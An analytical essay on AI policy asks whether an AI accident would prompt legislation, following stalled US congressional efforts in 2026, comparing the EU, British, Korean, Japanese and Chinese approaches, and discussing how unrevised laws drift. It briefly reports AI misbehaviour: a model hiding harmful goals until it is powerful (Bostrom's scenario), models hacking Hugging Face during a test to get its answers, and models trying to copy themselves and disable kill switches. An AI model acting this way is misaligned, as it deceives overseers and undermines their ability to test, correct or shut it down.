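People who work on AI risk use "warning shot" to mean an AI accident serious enough to alarm the public but limited enough that society recovers. They disagree about whether one would lead to regulation.

Those who expect an AI accident to move legislatures to act can point to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. A few large companies build frontier models, so the public might have an obvious company to blame, as it did after the 1989 spill. Advocates have also spent several years drafting proposals, so a bill could be ready while people are still alarmed. An accident might change votes as well as the agenda. In the earlier example of 100 senators, seven who wrongly thought an old law still worked were enough to block its repair, and a public failure of that law might show them that it doesn't.

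An AI disaster might not move a legislature to act, because people could disagree about its cause. If a criminal used an AI system to damage a power grid, one side would blame the model and the other would blame the criminal or the grid's poor security. DeLeo and colleagues describe a similar dispute after school shootings, when rival groups flood the debate with their own versions of the problem. Investigators might need months to establish what the AI system had contributed, and by then public interest could be fading, as in Downs's fourth stage.

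AI companies would have proposals ready too. Shootings led Republican states to loosen gun laws, and an AI accident could similarly help pass a weak national law that overrides stricter state ones. If people saw the accident as an attack by a foreign rival, Congress might spend more on military AI instead of regulating the companies. Funding for cyberdefence would be especially easy to pass, for the same reason that disaster relief is.

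The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, early AI systems cause accidents because they are not clever enough. Engineers make them more capable, accidents become rarer, and people wrongly conclude that smarter systems are safer. But a highly capable system with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to act on them, so this more dangerous kind of failure might come without warning. The scenario depends on the system hiding its goals successfully, and one that acted too early could itself alert people to the danger.

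Judging from the gun studies, a limited AI accident would very probably bring hearings and many new bills, but a federal law is much less certain. A law would be most likely if the victims were easy to see and nobody seriously disputed the cause. Even then, the bill most likely to pass would be one the minority party's leaders could accept, and it might leave out the rules that safety advocates care about most.

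## What has the US Congress done about AI, and why did the push of September 2026 stall?

AI first seriously alarmed Congress in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company's systems during a test. In September, people inside the leading AI companies warned publicly that the technology could cause human extinction. For a few days a bipartisan law looked possible, but the talks stopped before the end of the month.

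### Forums, a roadmap and a few narrow laws

By September 2026, Congress had been studying AI for three years. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from company heads, researchers, union leaders and civil-rights advocates. Schumer and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, published a roadmap in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and mostly left any rules for companies to committees. A House task force led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published 89 recommendations that December.

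Neither document was a bill. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, got a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The new Trump administration was wary of regulation, and Vice President JD Vance warned in February that too much of it "could kill a transformative industry", according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). Many Republicans instead tried to stop the states from regulating AI, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1 that July.

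Congress passed some AI measures, mostly where the victims were easy to see or the rules applied to the government itself. As of August 3, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected AI bills, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, on non-consensual sexual images. The defence authorisation for 2026 also required intelligence agencies to track how safe, effective and fair their AI models are, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, on AI-enabled sexual exploitation, and sent it to the House.

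### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In March 2026, Trump asked Congress for a light national framework for AI that would support the industry, keep some safeguards and override state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the aim was to have a bill on the president's desk that year, Axios reported in *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

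Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. The draft would also give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that would write voluntary standards. According to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, it would require independent safety audits, protect whistleblowers and make companies report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs.

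On July 23 the two sponsors introduced the part about the most powerful models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents. The largest would also face continuing assessments by independent verification organisations, which are private bodies the government would license to check whether the frameworks work.

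A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set most of the details later. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill would give this official 180 days to write rules on what a framework must contain, how to license the verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework count as substantial. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill summary on BillTrack50. States could no longer impose new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but they would keep their powers to protect consumers and children.

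The bill partly avoids the problem of definitions that go out of date. It uses thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending to determine which companies it covers, and the Under Secretary could raise them without a new law. But the summary from Trahan's office mentions only raising them. If a small company learned to build a dangerous model cheaply, bringing it under the rules would apparently take another act of Congress.

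The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. A House Republican privacy bill was also stuck in Energy and Commerce, with no timetable for advancing it, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

The Senate already had a much simpler proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced in September 2025. It would create an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of human control. Hawley called it "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). A year after introducing it, he and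 Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's July test was meant to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, the models hacked Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers.

The breach was sudden and unusual, like Birkland's focusing events, but it had no victims to show on television. Congress responded with new proposals and no law, much as the research on mass shootings would suggest. In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a bill requiring companies to keep a "kill switch" that lets people shut a model down at short notice. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Semafor points out that this could be hard to carry out,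 because models have already been caught trying to copy themselves and disable such switches.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, asked for a committee vote on it in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill's main provisions date from the June draft, so the breach gave its sponsors a new argument for an existing proposal. Hawley opened an inquiry and sent OpenAI 16 questions. In the letter, he called the company's conduct "reckless" (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026).

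### Three weeks in September

After the breach, the Senate didn't come close to a bill until Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI soon went public with similar fears. A resignation harms nobody, so it doesn't fit the definition of a focusing event. But by then several more AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems, and research on disasters suggests that a policy window is more likely to open after a series of events than after one.

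On September 9 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, called on Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. "The AI policy window is open, for now," he wrote. The next day Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that Thune, by then the majority leader, was working on a bill with Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill built on the Thune–Klobuchar bill from the previous Congress. Gold's sources thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027 and expected its introduction as early as the next week.

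The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require AI companies to show that they take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof, a Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

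But by September 11, the negotiators were disagreeing over how far the bill should go. On September 14, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On September 15, Thune wondered aloud whether the bill would get "any traction", and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said a vote was unlikely. Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that day, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election.

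Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the election was "essentially shut" by September 16. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a smaller idea, a kill switch that companies would control themselves. He thought a broader AI bill was impossible before the election and probably also in the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

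On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that there would be no committee vote before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said in Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The same day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat.

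The talks did not end for good. *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026), from Newsquawk, relays a Punchbowl News report that the three senators nearly had a proposal, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The report relies on unnamed sources. If it is right, the companies' public support for regulation did not extend to every form of regulation.

### Why opponents held back

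Speaker Johnson thought the warnings about extinction were overstated and that Congress should not "smother American innovation". He argued that AI companies could police themselves and should slow down if they thought it necessary, without government orders. He also thought a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its lead over China. On September 29, after Trump and several AI executives met for lunch at the White House, Johnson praised a statement of industry principles that included internal controls and outside review. He promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to a bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

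The argument about China is strongest against a pause. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, was planning a bill to impose one, but neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Senate draft included one. Audits and incident reports would slow American companies much less than a pause would. Opponents could reply that both texts would let the government stop a particular model, and that a badly judged order could delay an important release while Chinese developers continued.

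Johnson's reasoning about China also weakens the case for self-regulation. If the United States can't slow down alone because China would overtake it, an AI company can't easily slow down alone either, because its rivals would overtake it. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

Trump said the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In the post where he called the danger a hoax, he also cited China's refusal to hold AI back and asked why industry leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them. One possible reason is that a company may accept a costly rule if its competitors have to follow it too. A more cynical one is that large companies can afford audits that would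 ruin smaller rivals, although the FRONTIER Act targets the largest developers.

Cruz wanted national rules to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", but thought Warner's bill gave too much power to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and that independent judges should have a role. Cruz also described AI as a race with China and said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". Warner's request fit that description, since the bill didn't have a number yet, but Cruz's group had not published its text either.

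Some Republicans wanted industry to move first. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" but suggested that companies write their own rules, parts of which Congress could later make law. The White House allowed for this approach in a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump and the executives signed on September 29.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, also resisted. She wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Many AI safety advocates disliked the approach of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors for the same reason. A bill was likely to lose some of these Democrats if it satisfied Cruz on state laws, and to lose Cruz if it was strict but left those laws in place.

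### Which stream was missing?

In Kingdon's terms, the problem was clearly visible by mid-September. Warner said he hadn't spoken to a single member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing. Proposals were available, but there were too many, and the bill with the best prospects in the Senate was unfinished. In the politics stream, public concern was rising, but the president and the Speaker resisted new rules. Signé's refinement distinguishes an agenda window from a decision window, and only the agenda window opened.

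Lack of time was probably the least important reason for the stall. In March 2020 the Senate passed the CARES Act six days after Mitch McConnell published the first version, because leaders of both parties and the president wanted a law. In September 2026 the negotiators had not agreed on a text that Congress could pass before the recess.

The president's opposition was a bigger obstacle. Johnson controlled the House floor and agreed with Trump, so a Senate bill would have stalled in the House until after the election, and senators had little reason to make painful concessions for it. Yet Trump's support would probably not have been enough. The White House had asked Congress for an AI law in March, and six months later nobody had written one that could pass both chambers. The main dispute in both periods was over how much state law to override and what federal duties to put in its place.

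Disagreement over the content therefore best explains why the Senate talks stopped, though Trump and Johnson would probably have stopped any strict bill at the next stage. This judgment depends on one case and on what the negotiators chose to tell reporters. Cruz, for example, had an interest in blaming the lack of a deal rather than the president. Still, the case exposes a gap in the advice to have a proposal ready before the window opens. The FRONTIER Act was ready, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had been ready for a year, but neither had the agreement of the people who could block it.

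### After the November elections

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December. Unless it passes one in the lame-duck session, the FRONTIER Act and the other bills will lapse when this Congress ends. Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026).

The new majority will control the committees and the House floor, so Johnson can no longer keep an AI bill from a vote. Democrats can also hold hearings and demand documents, and some want a select committee on AI. But the pivotal votes needed to pass a bill will change much less than control of the agenda. With 47 Democrats in the old Senate, ending a filibuster took at least 13 Republicans. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need with the smallest possible Democratic majorities, 51 senators and 218 representatives, if every Democrat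 supported it and every member voted.

| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 9 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 72 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 16 |

Each extra Democratic seat reduces the number of Republicans needed by one. Overriding a Trump veto of a strict bill would still require many Republicans to vote against their own president. Hawley has called for mandatory testing before release, but few Republican senators had publicly gone that far by the end of September.

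A veto is likely for a bill like Warner's, but not for every AI bill. Trump could still gain from a national law, because it could override state rules that the administration dislikes. Democrats could offer that override in return for mandatory audits and incident reports. Cantwell's objection to preemption depended on the strength of the federal standard, so such a trade may be possible. Curry and Lee found that successful bills often rest on trades like this. But the votes of Democrats who are happy with California's rules matter too, and they have little reason to give up those rules for a weaker national law.

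Must-pass bills offer another way around the pivots. Trump vetoed the annual defence authorisation bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. An AI provision in a defence bill could therefore benefit from a much larger coalition than any AI bill could attract on its own.

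Getting a provision into the defence bill is difficult. In late 2025 the White House tried to add a ban on new state AI laws to it, but Thune doubted that this could succeed because "both sides are kind of dug in", according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. The final bill left out the ban but included the testing rules for intelligence agencies. Defence negotiators tend to drop anything that could endanger the whole bill, so the measures that survive are usually ones that nobody powerful strongly opposes.

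The defence bill for 2027 has run into similar trouble. The House passed its version, and a Senate committee had approved another by mid-October. Senators also sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI, which could let rival companies agree to slow down together (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). The bill was still pending in mid-November, when Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged colleagues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) to leave out export controls on AI chips. A Democratic Congress will write its first defence bill in 2027, and that bill would be more likely to include a rule on AI models the Pentagon buys than one covering every frontier developer.

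## Do legislatures with fewer blocking points keep pace with AI?

Places where laws pass more easily haven't consistently done better at regulating AI, so gridlock may not be the main reason that Congress has no law on frontier models. Britain has no AI law, even though its government can get almost any bill through Parliament. The European Union passed the first comprehensive AI law, and most of its laws need the approval of both the European Parliament and a large majority of 27 national governments.

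### Two reasons why law lags

The legal scholar Gary Marchant uses "pacing problem" to mean technology's tendency to change faster than the rules that govern it. His book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) applies the idea to the legal system. In *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (ASU News, 2018), Marchant adds that governments traditionally judged whether a product was safe and effective, but new technologies also raise questions outside that work, such as privacy.

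David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In Collingridge's example, a government in 1908 could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early knowledge is poor because a young technology keeps changing form and many of its effects appear only after people use it on a large scale.

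Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats Collingridge's dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem, but the two have different remedies. A faster legislature would reduce the pacing problem, but in the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma it would only be guessing sooner about a technology's effects.

Collingridge's account fits some AI models better than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it within hours, which no carmaker could do. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can't take back the copies, so those models enter Collingridge's late stage on the day of release.

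### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act mostly sorted AI systems by use. Software for screening job applicants, for example, counted as "high-risk" and was subject to requirements such as record-keeping and human oversight. A general-purpose chatbot fitted this scheme badly because its maker couldn't list everything people would do with it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a week before the EU's national governments agreed their position on the draft AI Act. That position left most of the detail on general-purpose AI for later. In June 2023, the European Parliament added duties for the underlying models. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models, partly to protect European start-ups. The three countries had almost half of the EU's population and needed only one more ally to block the law. In December, they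 accepted a compromise that reserved the strictest duties for the most powerful models, identified mainly by the computing power used in training.

According to the law firm CMS, the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but CMS reports that technical standards and official guidance were late and that national authorities were slow to form. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still drafts in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The EU therefore passed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to move the dates. It appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, nine days before the old deadline, and took effect on July 27, according to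 White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit decisions, now have until December 2, 2027 to comply. Systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery have until August 2, 2028. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake these later deadlines for a broad pause. The amendment also added a ban on "nudification" apps.

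The Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025, so the EU took eight months to change an Act that had taken more than three years to pass. The number of blocking points was the same both times, but this time doing nothing would have forced companies to obey duties that nobody had fully explained. Krehbiel's model predicts quick agreement when the people who could block a change find the status quo that unattractive. Late standards were probably not the only motive, since in July 2025 dozens of European companies had publicly asked for a two-year delay.

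The EU's AI Act took 39 months to get from proposal to entry into force, and the stand-alone high-risk duties will apply 40 months after that. Blocking may explain part of the first period but little of the second, which began after lawmakers had agreed on the Act. The slow start also had a benefit, because if the Commission's draft had passed within a year, the Act would have contained almost nothing about the models behind ChatGPT.

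### Britain's missing bill

Labour won 63% of the seats in the House of Commons in July 2024. The House of Lords can delay a bill, but by convention it doesn't block one that the governing party promised in its manifesto. Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *The King’s Speech and the AI Bill*. The July 2024 King's Speech, which set out the government's plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms. The 2026 speech didn't mention an AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

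After Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, parliamentary committees soon pressed his government to act on AI. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards. For example, the government has no legal power to demand access to a model before release, and companies have no general duty to report serious AI incidents. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

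That autumn the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an audience that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in the article thought he was overstating the law, which lets copyright owners sue a developer but doesn't forbid training as such. In September, Narayan (2026) had told the business committee's chair that the government was considering every option.

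On November 30 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", an agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. When asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government had no timetable for a bill, but he accepted that some safeguards might have to start before the G20 summit in November 2027.

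Britain has a reasonable case for seeking a G20 agreement before legislating. Most leading models come from American and Chinese companies, and a British law can't control how those companies train them. But the EU has the same problem and still set duties for models sold in its market, and Britain could on its own require incident reports from companies that operate there. The G20 works by consensus, so a government with very few blocking points at home has moved the issue to a forum where any member, including the United States or China, can block an agreement.

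Burnham had strong reasons to hurry. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the AI Security Institute had written to him that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed its uncertainty. A recent cyberattack had also hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said its speed suggested the attackers had used AI. As part of its response, the government promised to pass a cybersecurity bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government was evidently willing to legislate on cyberattacks, though not yet on AI itself.

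### South Korea and Japan

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, twelve days after the National Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The opposition controlled the Assembly and relations between the parties were extremely poor, but almost no one voted against the bill. Earlier AI bills had lapsed that May, when the previous Assembly's term ended.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, making the country the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI law (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). The act requires labels on AI-generated content, safety measures for frontier models, and closer oversight of systems used in sensitive fields such as health care. But its text gave few details of these duties (Eichen, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*).

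South Korea's ministry in charge follows a "minimum regulation" approach and will generally delay investigations and fines for at least the first year, according to the US International Trade Administration. The maximum fine for failing to label AI content is 30 million won, about $20,400. The safety measures for frontier models depend on the computing power used in training, so they will probably cover very few systems, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*.

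South Korean lawmakers were trying to change the act within months. Ahn (2026), in *From Managing High-Risk AI to Easing Content Labels*, counted nine amendment bills between June 22 and August 3. One would let the government designate and manage models that threaten national security, because its sponsors thought the act's general provisions were too weak for the latest systems. Another would require companies to set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. Others would loosen the law, for example by exempting simple photo editing from the labelling rule. Introducing a bill is easy, and all nine were still at an early stage in August.

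Japan moved even faster. Its government submitted an AI bill in February 2025, four months after the ruling coalition lost its majority in the lower house. Parliament passed the bill in May, and it was fully in force by September. The law sets up a national AI strategy and asks companies to cooperate with it. The government can investigate misuse and give advice, but the law imposes no fines. The government could pass the bill quickly without a majority because it contained little for opponents to block.

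### China's agency rules

The Communist Party controls China's legislature, and no opposition party can block a bill there. But China still had no general AI statute in November 2026, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). The cabinet had announced in 2023 that it would work towards one. In April 2025 Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of the legislature, saw no urgency and favoured more research, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). Officials have since promised to speed up work on the legislation.

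Agencies wrote rules in the meantime. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and a heavily revised version took effect on August 15, as DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) describes. In December 2025 the regulator published another draft, on AI companions that imitate human personalities, according to the legal publisher Chambers. The regulator and four other agencies issued the final rules on April 10, 2026. According to a University of Cologne blog, they are the first national rules of their kind and treat emotional dependence as a risk in itself.

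The legislature has also added AI to older laws. It amended the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, and in August 2026 it was considering a road-safety revision with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Rules made quickly don't necessarily protect the public, because a system with few blocking points also gives people few ways to stop officials from weakening a rule. Zhang (2024) argues that China's generative AI rules and similar local laws offer the public little protection and mainly signaled to the industry that the government wanted it to grow. The 2023 revision supports this reading, since the final rules exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public.

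### How much of the delay comes from blocking?

The table shows how long each place took and how many new flagship models OpenAI released in that time, counting GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1, GPT-5 and GPT-6. One company's releases are a crude measure of progress, but they give a sense of scale. For unfinished efforts, both figures run to early December 2026.

| Rules | Start | Rules apply | Months | New flagship models |
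| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 3 |
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | At least 5 |
| EU, high-risk systems in products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 | At least 5 |
| South Korea | Mid-2024 | January 2026 | About 20 | 2 |
| Japan | February 2025 | September 2025 | 6 | 1 |
| China, generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 0 |
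| Britain | July 2024 (promise) | No bill | 28 so far | 3 |
| United States, Thune–Klobuchar bill | November 2023 | Lapsed, no successor passed | 36 so far | 3 |

The results depend heavily on the starting dates. South Korea's figure would more than triple if counted from the first AI bills in 2020. Six places are also too few to separate the effect of blocking points from that of their other differences. But the table suggests that a rule's content matters at least as much as the number of people who can stop it, since the quickest statute has no penalties and the strictest has taken longest to apply.

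Blocking best explains the American delay, and it nearly stopped the EU's rules for general-purpose models in 2023. Uncertainty better explains the EU's later postponement, because officials hadn't worked out in time what the high-risk duties meant in practice. Britain and China mostly chose to wait.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a government has held off on regulating AI by choice or out of uncertainty, since a minister who dislikes regulation can always ask for more evidence. One clue is whether the government is trying to reduce the uncertainty. Britain funds an institute that tests frontier models, which suggests that some of its caution is sincere. But Narayan argues that copyright law already stops frontier development, and that argument is a reason to do nothing whatever the institute learns.

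Legislatures with few blocking points still have a large advantage, because waiting is less dangerous for them. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed an emergency coronavirus law within a week of its introduction, and a government with a comfortable majority could do the same after an AI disaster, provided it had a workable bill. Congress moved almost as fast that month, but only because the leaders of both parties and the president agreed. American lawmakers who wait for better evidence about AI risk being unable to act on it when it comes. Acting early is also riskier for them, because the blocking points in Congress would make a mistaken law hard to repair.

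## What happens to old laws when nobody updates them?

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but older laws still apply to the companies that build them, and the effects of those laws drift as the technology changes. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that such drift is often political. A group that gains from a law's decay only has to stop others from updating it, which doesn't require a majority.

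Hacker's main example is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which mostly concerned pensions. A clause that almost nobody noticed at the time exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer financed them directly. Until then, only the states had regulated private health insurance, and most plans pooled the medical risks of workers from many firms. Companies rushed to set up their own plans to escape the state rules. When states later tried to extend coverage to uninsured people, the clause hindered them, and employers could keep the exemption just by preventing Congress from revising it.

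That clause was a form of preemption, so it is relevant to the bills that would override state AI laws. If Congress removed the states' powers over AI and then deadlocked on replacing them, the gap would last as long as the deadlock.

Hacker accepts that some drift is accidental, but Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, define drift more narrowly, as people deliberately holding a policy in place while its surroundings change. They contrast it with conversion, in which people redirect an old law to a purpose its makers didn't intend. For example, Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade", but corporations persuaded federal courts that union organising restrained trade too.

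According to Hacker, the kind of change depends on how hard it is to pass a new law and how hard it is to redirect the old one.

| | Old law is hard to redirect | Old law is easy to redirect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New law is hard to pass | Drift | Conversion |
| New law is easy to pass | Layering, or adding a new law beside the old one | Revision or repeal |

Congress has difficulty passing laws on AI, so precise older laws will tend to drift, meaning that their effects change with the technology while their text stays the same. Officials and lawyers will try to put vaguer laws to new uses.

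### The minimum wage

The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index rose from 215.351 that month to 337.511 in October 2026, so $7.25 now buys what $4.63 bought in 2009, a loss of 36%. The wage would have to be $11.36 to buy what it did then. The Economic Policy Institute puts the loss at 30%, partly because it uses a "chained" price index, which accounts for shoppers switching to cheaper goods and so rises more slowly.

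Congress has raised the federal minimum wage 22 times since 1938 but never tied it to prices, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Minimum Wage*. The current gap between increases is the longest so far. Inflation has greatly reduced the minimum's real value, which benefits employers of low-paid workers, without anyone in Congress having to vote for a cut. A blocking minority isn't solely responsible, since a 2021 attempt to raise the wage to $15 won only 42 votes in the Senate, short of a majority.

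Many workers have escaped the drift because states and cities set higher minimums. Bourne and Miller (2026), in *The $7.25 Minimum Wage Myth*, calculate that the average legal minimum, weighted by working-age population, rose from $7.45 in 2010 to $12.13, an 8% increase after inflation. Workers in states that still use $7.25 missed this increase, but the average shows that failing to update a federal law matters less where another level of government is free to act.

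Workers lose roughly what employers gain from inflation, so the two sides have no common interest in updating the law. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin, 2016) contrasts this with cases where an ageing law hurts everyone. When cars spread through American cities in the early twentieth century, the old traffic rules failed to prevent thousands of deaths. All sides agreed that the rules had to change, but the new ones favoured drivers over pedestrians because drivers had more political power.

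In their model, whoever writes the repair can get a policy change in exchange. Take the earlier Senate of 100 members, where senator 34 could block a stricter law, and suppose the law stands at 40. Senator 34's dislike of the law grows with the square of its distance from 34, so the senator loses 6 × 6, or 36 points. If the law then starts to work badly and every senator loses 28 points as a result, senator 34's total loss rises to 64. Senator 34 would also lose 64 points under a repaired law at 42, eight steps away, so a senator who thinks only of the present would accept it. The sponsor would then have moved the law two steps.

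Callander and Martin find that legislators fix a decaying law promptly if everyone sees the decay at the same time. If one side sees it earlier, the other may reject deals that would help both, and the damage builds up. In this case, slow decay does more harm than sudden decay, because a sudden crisis brings a quick response. This is worrying for AI, since companies are usually the first to learn that a rule no longer fits their models.

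### Giving an agency the power to adjust

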